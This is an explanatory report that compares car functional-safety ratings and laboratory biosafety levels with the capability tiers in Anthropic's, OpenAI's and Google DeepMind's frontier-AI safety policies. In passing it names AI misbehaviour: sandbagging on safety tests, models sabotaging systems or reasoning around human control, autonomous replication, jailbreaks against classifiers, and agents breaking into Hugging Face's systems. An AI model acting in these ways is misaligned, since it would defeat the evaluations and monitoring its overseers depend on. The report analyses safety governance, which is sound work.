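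The split is valid only if the two elements are independent. One definition of independence in *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the engineering software company Ansys, is the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement. A shared sensor or power supply could cause such a failure, as could shared software faults, which are harder to rule out. Schildbach cites research in which separate teams writing the same program were likely to make the same errors, so a second version is weak evidence of independence. Even unrelated programs can interfere with each other if they run on one controller, so all of them must meet the highest ASIL among them unless the engineers can keep their memory and timing separate.

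### Parts whose final use is unknown

A chip maker often doesn't know whether a microcontroller will end up in a braking system or a headlight, so it has no item to analyse and no driving situations to rate. ISO 26262 therefore allows a supplier to develop a part as a *safety element out of context*, using assumed requirements. The supplier might assume that customers will need ASIL D, that the power supply will stay within certain limits and that another device will monitor the chip. It records these assumptions in a safety manual. The carmaker then has to check that they hold in the car, and change the design or do further analysis if they don't.

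The manual also lets engineers use a part that they can't fully analyse on their own. In Schildbach's example, it gives a controller's rate as 3 failures per billion hours, including faults that wouldn't violate the safety goal. Under an ASIL D limit of 10, this leaves 7 for the rest of the hardware. AUTOSAR's headlight example likewise bases its treatment of microcontroller faults on the supplier's data.

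The element is out of context only in that its supplier doesn't know which vehicle it will go into. The supplier still knows that a microcontroller has to carry out instructions correctly and on time, and can test for that.

### What the method takes for granted

ISO 26262 was developed around functions like airbags and stability control, whose purpose engineers can state in a sentence or two. Schildbach doubts that anyone can write a complete and consistent list of requirements for an automated vehicle, which has to cope with weather, animals, other drivers and failing equipment. He writes that the number of requirements "explodes" and may even become infinite. Restricting the vehicle to a well-defined environment would make the task easier, partly because it leaves fewer situations to rate.

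The method also covers only harm from malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of the part on hazard analysis, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. NHTSA's analysts therefore left out cases in which the electronics worked properly but poor light made the lane sensors misread the road. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It borrows severity, exposure and controllability, but describes exposure in two different ways. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that one of the standard's notes describes exposure as the probability of meeting "triggering conditions", while the formal definition still refers to an operational situation.

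When something malfunctions, switching it off is supposed to leave the car in a safe state. If lane centring stops, a driver can still steer, but a car without a driver has to keep steering or stop safely, so its engineers can't rely on switching the function off.

Controllability depends even more directly on someone being there to react. In NHTSA's study, an unexpected loss of lane centring is ASIL B if the design keeps the driver engaged, but ASIL D if the driver may have stopped paying attention, even though the electronics and the road are the same. For vehicles that drive without human help, the analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and used C3 throughout. This is cautious, but it means controllability no longer distinguishes one hazard from another. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to restore the distinction with two further measures,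 "transferability" and "predictability", based on deliberately injected faults and on studies of people observing the vehicle.

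## How do capability tiers decide which safeguards a model needs?

Developers of frontier models start with a threat model, which describes a harm they want to prevent, and set a capability threshold at the ability that would make that harm much more likely. They then evaluate each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or if they can't show that it doesn't, they must put certain safeguards in place before going further. The ability alone triggers this requirement, so developers don't need an equivalent of the tank's demand rate or the car's driving situations.

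### From a threat model to a threshold

A *threat model* describes a specific way an AI model could lead to harm, including who would use it and what stops them today. For known chemical and biological weapons, the threat model involves many users having access to a model without safeguards, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Hardly any of them would want to cause mass deaths, but among millions a few might, and the model could supply the skill they lack.

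Developers can't write a threshold for every danger, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. The model's ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Tests must be able to track the ability as it grows. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also happen at once or be impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly, such as people losing skills because they rely on chatbots, would probably fail this last condition however many people it affected.

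Developers then describe the ability in a written threshold. Anthropic's is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training. OpenAI's is similar, but its baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date is sensible because if developers compared each model with whatever was already on the market, they could reach a very dangerous model in small steps, none of which counted as significant help.

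Neither company attaches a number to the threshold itself, so its evaluators have to decide which results would count as significant.

### Testing for the ability

Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as exams on laboratory methods, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

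Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early. The requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so inconclusive tests are a reason to add safeguards. If safeguards were required only after a model was proven dangerous, the developer could continue without them for as long as the tests were inconclusive.

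A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard, so Anthropic wants its testers to match the effort it expects from real adversaries. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it answer several times and keeping the best attempt. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI also considers the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. It responds by finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

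Developers also have to test early enough. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that too short for thorough testing. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, because nobody could say with confidence how large the margin needed to be.

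### What an AI Safety Level refers to

In September 2023 Anthropic used AI Safety Levels to sort models into classes:

- ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, whose information was too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic placed its own models of the time here.
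- ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act autonomously at a low level.
- ASL-4 and ASL-5 had names but no full definitions. Anthropic considered them too far from existing models, and expected them to involve much greater potential for misuse and much more autonomy.

Each class had matching safeguards, and people used "ASL-3" for both the model and its protections. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to the protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. The deployment standard covers how people can use the model, and the security standard covers how hard the model is to steal. A threshold can require either or both.

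The drawback of the old scheme was that it used one label for abilities that don't grow together. A model may be good at biology but poor at acting alone, and it makes little sense to require safeguards against both dangers when the model poses only one. When Anthropic announced the change, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

The change also lowered the requirements in one respect. Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. It had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. A model could therefore have counted as ASL-3 in 2023 and needed only ASL-2 safeguards a year later.

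Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, a problem SILs avoid because they are bands on a single numerical scale of failure. Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below, and has since stopped listing controls for future ASLs.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 before it was sure

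Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, which at the time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not clearly do so for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the ASL-2 standard.

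One of the tests behind the decision gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet, and people with access to Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. Someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon, so the trial couldn't show that Opus 4 was over the threshold. But the result made it hard to argue, as the policy required, that the model was far below it.

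The consequences of the two possible mistakes also favoured acting early. Adding unnecessary safeguards would have cost Anthropic money and blocked some harmless questions about biology, while leaving out necessary ones could have allowed irreversible harm. Anthropic also said that running the safeguards early would let it improve them and reduce their effect on ordinary users.

It could act quickly because it had been preparing for months. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for deployment safeguards in four layers. Suppose someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen:

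1. Access controls determine which rules apply. Most users get the standard safeguards, but Anthropic may relax them for an organisation it has vetted, such as one doing safety testing.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to spot dangerous content, check the question and then the answer while the model is still writing it, so they can stop the answer partway through.
3. Slower monitoring examines the conversation afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
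4. If the user has found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, staff try to detect it, retrain the classifiers and close the gap.

The security plan included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights, allowing only approved programs on staff computers, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that a novice was more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. This is reasonable up to a point, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The timing was also awkward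 because the policy was meant to settle the rules in advance.

### Anthropic's current policy

The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, uses a table to list the company's plans and its recommendations for the industry for each threshold.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
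| Models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, extended to well-funded teams |
| Models with the access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the level of risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
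| Models that automate or dramatically speed up the research of large, top-tier teams | Log and check all critical AI development, assess the models' alignment, and attempt ambitious security research | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

The columns differ most for novel weapons and automated research. For both, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels on the research institute RAND's scale for protecting model weights. SL4 is unrelated to SIL 4. Anthropic's own plan doesn't promise to reach SL4. The company will use the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but it won't commit to following them unilaterally.

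Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The most likely situation seems to be a third, in which several companies have similarly capable models and some are less careful. Anthropic may still pause then, but has not promised to.

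GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old policy had stricter written terms, but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have followed them while its competitors pulled ahead.

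Under the new policy, the decision depends on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, staff describe the threat models, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, they need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also seeks outside reviews of these reports.

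Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how complicated a capability threshold can become. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output may not be enough to reach that rate, because it may produce less than twice the progress.

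*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which tentatively found that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But judging a company's research as a whole is very different from the 2023 idea of testing a model and assigning it to a class.

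*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, had already found it plausible in July that Anthropic's models were over the threshold. Zinner reports that METR put the acceleration at 1.97, against a threshold of 2, based on figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. That estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the matter, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

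Some of the measures for this threshold were already in place. Anthropic had planned to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026 for its classifiers against biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic can also hold back a model for its own reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The delay is six weeks, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he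 could extend it in January if he isn't satisfied with the progress.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
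| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

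OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration in AI progress, while Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling. The figures use different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a developer could plausibly pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development. It also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with High abilities in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that can attack other people's systems may also be able to attack OpenAI's, including the software that monitors the model.

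A model with Critical abilities needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Version 2 of the framework didn't yet include a standard for these safeguards, so it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified one.

The first test of this rule came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Like Anthropic a year earlier, OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it was sure the model needed them.

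OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when someone opened a web page.

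By then, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk and released the model two days after the rating.

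It is debatable whether OpenAI ever halted development, as its framework seemed to require, because it only partly slowed its work for a few weeks. It paused some training for two weeks, but attributed the pause to an earlier incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In OpenAI's defence, the framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, and for most of August the company only suspected that Astra had. By the time it was sure, it had decided what the safeguards should be.

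### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines critical capability levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer mitigates it. They cover models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, and models that could accelerate or automate AI research. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to models that might reason their way around human control. Each level applies to a single area, so the framework doesn't give a model an overall grade.

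Google DeepMind's evaluators set an "alert threshold" for each capability level to warn them before a model reaches it. The company then draws up a response, which may include stronger security for the model's weights and safeguards on its use. For levels concerned with misuse, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. For levels concerned with AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use, where a model that speeds up research would mostly be used.

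The three developers' levels differ in how early their safeguards apply.

| Level | What it triggers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Filters during use, and security for as long as Anthropic stores the weights |
| Anthropic, automated research | Logging, alignment assessments, security research and detailed reporting | During development |
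| OpenAI, High | Security controls, and in most areas safeguards against misuse | Security during development, misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt until a standard for safeguards exists, then safeguards that meet it | During development and before release |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Security and a safety case | Safety case before public release |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Security and a safety case | Safety case also before large-scale internal use |

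### Why developers use capability as the trigger

Developers can test a model's abilities before anyone is harmed, whereas an engineer who waits for failures in the field learns about them from accidents. OpenAI, for example, established what Astra could do before customers had it. The reliability of such tests depends on the subject. Cybersecurity tests can closely resemble real attacks, and Astra broke into real software. In biology, evaluators have to infer what a novice could do in a laboratory from what people write on paper. Tests of automated research are also hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

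A capability trigger also works without an accident record, which seems to be the best argument for capability tiers. The tank's operator can estimate how often the tank would overfill, and can get the valve's failure rate from data on many similar valves. Nobody has such figures for pandemics started with the help of AI, and it would be absurd to wait for them. OpenAI says in a footnote that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

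The trigger also covers uses that nobody has listed. NHTSA's analysts could describe lane centring with 48 driving situations, but no such list would cover everything people do with a general-purpose model, so developers put the safeguards around the whole model. However, a harm triggers no safeguards unless someone has thought of it. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with "research categories", such as nuclear threats and autonomous replication, which it studies without yet having full thresholds.

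Finally, developers can set the rules in advance, before they have a finished model and a strong commercial reason to release it. Anthropic considers the pressure to prepare a success of its early policy, and it had a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards seven months before it activated them. But the rules have not stayed fixed for long. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, four months before it announced that it had met the threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while still determining whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

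## What was taken from biosafety levels, and does the comparison hold?

Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how strictly laboratories should contain dangerous organisms. Each biosafety level (BSL) combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the levels in a manual first issued in 1984. The current version is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The agencies call the manual advisory, but they acknowledged in the previous edition, CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), that laws had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances.

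### The four levels

Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. The table draws on *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, North Dakota State University's chart of the manual's fifth edition, and on *BSL designations*, a shorter list from the University of Richmond.

| Level | Type of agent | Main requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSL-1 | Doesn't consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Open bench, sink, laboratory coats and gloves | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
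| BSL-2 | Causes human disease, and infects people through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes, nose or mouth | Limited access, warning signs, precautions with needles, ventilated cabinets for work that may splash or make a fine spray | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe it in | Two sets of doors, air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it, vaccination of staff for some work | The tuberculosis bacterium |
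| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with a high risk of infection through the air and usually no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving, a separate building or isolated zone | Ebola virus |

Biosafety levels have no target failure rate, so a laboratory can meet BSL-3 without calculating how often a pathogen might escape. In this respect they are much closer to ASLs than to SILs.

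### The organism and the work

Biologists also sort organisms into four *risk groups*, which are easy to confuse with the four biosafety levels. In its guidelines for genetic research, NIH assigns the group by how the organism affects healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Organisms in Risk Group 1 aren't associated with disease in healthy adults. Organisms in Risk Group 2 rarely cause serious disease, and a treatment or vaccine is often available. Organisms in Risk Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, but for Group 4 there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

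A laboratory sets the biosafety level for the specific work it plans to do. It starts from the organism's risk group, then considers what staff will do with the organism, including how much they will grow and whether the procedure could put droplets into the air. The resulting level may be higher or lower than the risk group number.

HIV, for example, is in Risk Group 3, but NIH recommends BSL-2 for handling blood samples from infected people. Staff who concentrate the virus, or grow enough of it for research, can stay in a BSL-2 laboratory but should add the practices and equipment of BSL-3. Work with industrial volumes requires a BSL-3 laboratory. The virus is the same in all these cases, but a spill or a spray would expose people to very different amounts of it. (Neither ASLs nor OpenAI's levels rise with quantity in this way.)

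Working with animals can also raise the level. Laboratories may culture dengue viruses at BSL-2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for injecting them into animals or studying how they spread. A weakened strain that has irreversibly lost what made it dangerous may qualify for a lower level than its parent strain.

CDC calls the underlying principle "protocol-driven risk assessment" and explains that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also distinguishes risk groups from biosafety levels, calling them "related but not equivalent". This draft policy from August would replace NIH's guidelines and cover all biohazards.

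### What Anthropic carried over

Three features of the laboratory scheme reappear in Anthropic's:

- The levels have an order, and a higher number means stricter measures.
- Containment grows with the danger. Anthropic called this being "proportional" in its May 2025 policy, and meant that the riskiest models should get the most stringent safeguards while other models keep more flexibility.
- The controls come first. A laboratory generally needs its biosafety committee's approval before it starts work with dangerous organisms, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

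Risk groups also take account of treatments and vaccines, and Anthropic similarly considered defences when it set its thresholds. It justified ASL-3 protections against models helping with weapons partly by arguing that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. It set no threshold for cyberattacks in that policy because the same abilities might help defenders.

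Biologists assign a risk group to an organism and a biosafety level to the work done with it. Anthropic's original scheme did not make this distinction and used a single level for the equivalent of both. Since Anthropic revised the scheme in October 2024, its capability thresholds have resembled risk groups and its ASLs biosafety levels.

But when a laboratory goes from a risk group to a biosafety level, someone looks at the procedure and may move the level up or down. Anthropic's 2025 policy mostly lacked this step. The threshold directly determined the required ASL, whatever people were going to do with the model. The main exception was that Anthropic could relax its filters for an organisation it had vetted.

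### How much people know before they start

Staff who handle tuberculosis bacteria already know how the disease spreads, how serious it is and which drugs treat it, whereas a developer learns what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. What the model can do can also change later, since the same weights may do much more once the model can search the web and run code. Anthropic's rule of reassessing after six months of improvements applied to existing models as well as new ones. The company used a fixed period because it had no better way to estimate the improvements' effect.

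This difference is smaller than it first appears, because biologists also work with organisms they don't fully understand. In May 2020, CDC issued interim guidelines for handling COVID-19 samples at BSL-3, based on the data then available, and NIH provisionally treated the virus as Risk Group 3. NIH didn't revise that guidance until December 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Familiar organisms are sometimes reclassified too. NIH (2024) moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus into Risk Group 2 to match the containment advice in the biosafety manual.

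Some researchers also make organisms that have never existed. Under the draft policy, NIH must set the containment for a novel organism before work begins if the manual lists no risk group or recommended containment for it. For an organism assembled from several sources, the researchers look up the risk group of each source, work out what the borrowed sequences do, and consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than its parts. They start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

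A newly trained model is much more like one of these organisms than like a tube of tuberculosis bacteria. If developers followed the same rule, they would choose safeguards before training, based on a pessimistic forecast of the model's abilities, and relax them only when tests gave them good reason. OpenAI's requirement of safeguards during development for Critical models comes fairly close. Anthropic's precautionary activation of ASL-3 took a similar approach, but only at release, when the model already existed. The forecast would also be harder for developers than for biologists, who at least know which organisms the sequences came from and what the sequences did in them. Developers have to extrapolate from earlier models and the amount of computing power used in training.

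### Staying inside and going out

The comparison breaks down much more seriously when a developer releases a model. A pathogen is supposed to stay in the laboratory, and NIH's draft would require an institution to notify the agency immediately of any release that could put the surrounding community at risk. By contrast, developers train most models so that as many people as possible can use them.

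Biologists sometimes want their products to leave the laboratory, and biosafety levels are then of little use. NIH's draft excludes deliberate releases into the environment from its definition of laboratory research. It covers clinical trials in which researchers give people, for instance, a modified virus, but it notes that these mostly take place in clinics that don't conform to any biosafety level. There, the biosafety committee considers questions such as how staff administer the product and whether patients will shed it. A developer about to release a model has to answer similar questions about what happens when the product reaches people, and the four levels offer little guidance on them.

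The comparison with biosafety levels fits Anthropic's security standard better than its deployment standard. The security standard is close to laboratory containment because it keeps the model's weights inside the company. The deployment standard has to let millions of people use the model while stopping a few of them from using it for weapons, and a laboratory that handles Ebola has no similar task. Neither the security standard nor a biosafety level can contain a model once its developer has published the weights, as many developers do.

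### Accidents and intentions

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) distinguishes biosafety, the prevention of unintentional exposure and release, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft, unauthorised access and misuse. Biosafety levels mainly address accidents, while Anthropic's ASL-3 protections mainly address people who want to steal a model or use it to make a weapon. Although these protections draw on biosafety, their purpose is therefore closer to biosecurity. The manual covers biosecurity in a separate chapter, which includes keeping an inventory, controlling sensitive information and checking staff.

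A model's filters can become less effective even though nothing in them has changed, because people looking for jailbreaks study them and share what they find. By contrast, a biosafety cabinet that contained a bacterium last year will probably contain it this year if staff maintain the cabinet, since the bacterium doesn't look for gaps in the laboratory's procedures. Anthropic plans to detect new jailbreaks and retrain its classifiers in response, which has no close equivalent in the design of a BSL-3 laboratory.

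Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial exception, because the danger comes from the model inside the company's own systems. Guarding against that danger seems closer to containing an organism, although a model might also look for gaps in the containment.

### WHO's move away from fixed levels

Early editions of WHO's laboratory manual, first published in 1983, described risk groups and biosafety levels much as the American agencies do. In the fourth edition, WHO stopped organising its advice around them. It considered them a logical starting point, but found that they had led people to believe that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. WHO explains that the risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. It gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to staff until they come into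 contact with the blood.

WHO had other reasons. A review of recent laboratory infections had found that most were caused by human factors, not by failures of engineered protections. People had worn the wrong protective equipment or none, ignored risk assessments, pricked themselves with needles or lacked training. A more expensive ventilation system would have prevented few of these infections. WHO also wanted advice that poorer countries could afford. Newer molecular methods let laboratories make many diagnoses without growing large amounts of the organism, so a laboratory that chose its building by risk group alone could pay for containment it didn't need.

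The fourth edition has three sets of measures:

- *Core requirements* apply to all work with biological agents, even when the risk is minimal. They include good basic technique, training and waste management.
- *Heightened control measures* apply when the core requirements alone can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- *Maximum containment measures* are for work with very high risks, especially where an escape could be catastrophic.

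To choose its safety measures, a laboratory estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be, then decides what risk is acceptable. It later reviews the measures it chose. If the remaining risk is still too high, it has to add measures or stop the work. A laboratory that sequences the COVID-19 virus from patients' swabs might add only a few heightened measures to the core requirements, while one that grows the virus in quantity would need many more.

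The three sets still run from lenient to strict, and the strictest is still for the most dangerous work, so the break is smaller than it may sound. The main change is in the middle set, where a laboratory can choose the measures that suit its procedure instead of adopting a whole package.

Fixed classes still have supporters. When NIH began its reform, ABSA (2026), the American biosafety association, asked it to keep risk groups, arguing that people around the world understand them and use them as one element of a risk assessment. This is compatible with WHO's approach, since WHO objects to letting the class alone determine the assessment. NIH has not decided, and in its August draft it asks for comments on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified organisms.

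A more serious problem with case-by-case assessment is that two laboratories may judge the same work differently. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". WHO asks laboratories to use a standardised method so that others can repeat and compare their assessments, and points them to templates and checklists. That should help, but a small laboratory with little expertise may find it easier to follow a fixed list than to defend its own estimate of a risk, and small laboratories in poorer countries are among those WHO most wanted to help.

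Anthropic's move away from fixed lists of controls is similar. WHO's criticism of risk groups also applies to capability tiers, and is close to McDermid and colleagues' point about judging an ability outside any application. However, a laboratory can assess its procedures because it knows what they are and who will carry them out. A developer knows this about its own researchers and perhaps a few vetted customers, so it could reasonably adjust safeguards for them case by case. It knows very little about what everyone else will do with the model, which is a good reason to keep a fixed minimum of protection for general use.

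## Can a general-purpose model be given a severity, exposure and controllability rating?

Engineers can rate a product built on a general-purpose model if they know who will use it and for what. Rating the model itself is much harder, because it may write a slogan for one customer and recommend a drug dose to another. The exercise below applies the ISO 26262 ratings to one model in three uses. It is only illustrative, because ISO limits the standard to electronic systems in series-production road vehicles and the ratings here are guesses. Even for cars, ratings depend on expert judgement, according to *SAFARI*.

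### One model in three uses

An advertising agency uses the model to draft advertisements, which its staff edit. The worst likely error is a false or embarrassing claim. That could cost the agency money, but nobody would get hurt, so the severity is S0 and there is no ASIL. A cautious team might imagine an advertisement that exaggerates how well a shoe grips, and choose S1, E4 and C1. These add up to 6, which gives a rating of QM, meaning the agency's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

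A hospital uses the same model to suggest drug doses, and a nurse checks each one before giving the drug. Suppose the model suggests ten times the right dose of a strong painkiller. The overdose could kill the patient, so the severity is S3. Suggesting doses is all the product does, so the exposure is E4. A nurse who knows the usual range would probably notice the error. If between 90 and 99% of nurses would, the controllability is C2. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

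A patient at home asks the model the same question and gets the same wrong answer. Severity and exposure don't change, but most patients don't know the usual range to check the answer against. If fewer than 90% would avoid the overdose, the controllability is C3, the sum is 10 and the level is ASIL D.

| Use | Harmful error | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
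| Drafting advertisements | False claim about a product | S0 or S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| Suggesting doses to a nurse | Tenfold overdose | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Suggesting doses to a patient alone | Tenfold overdose | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

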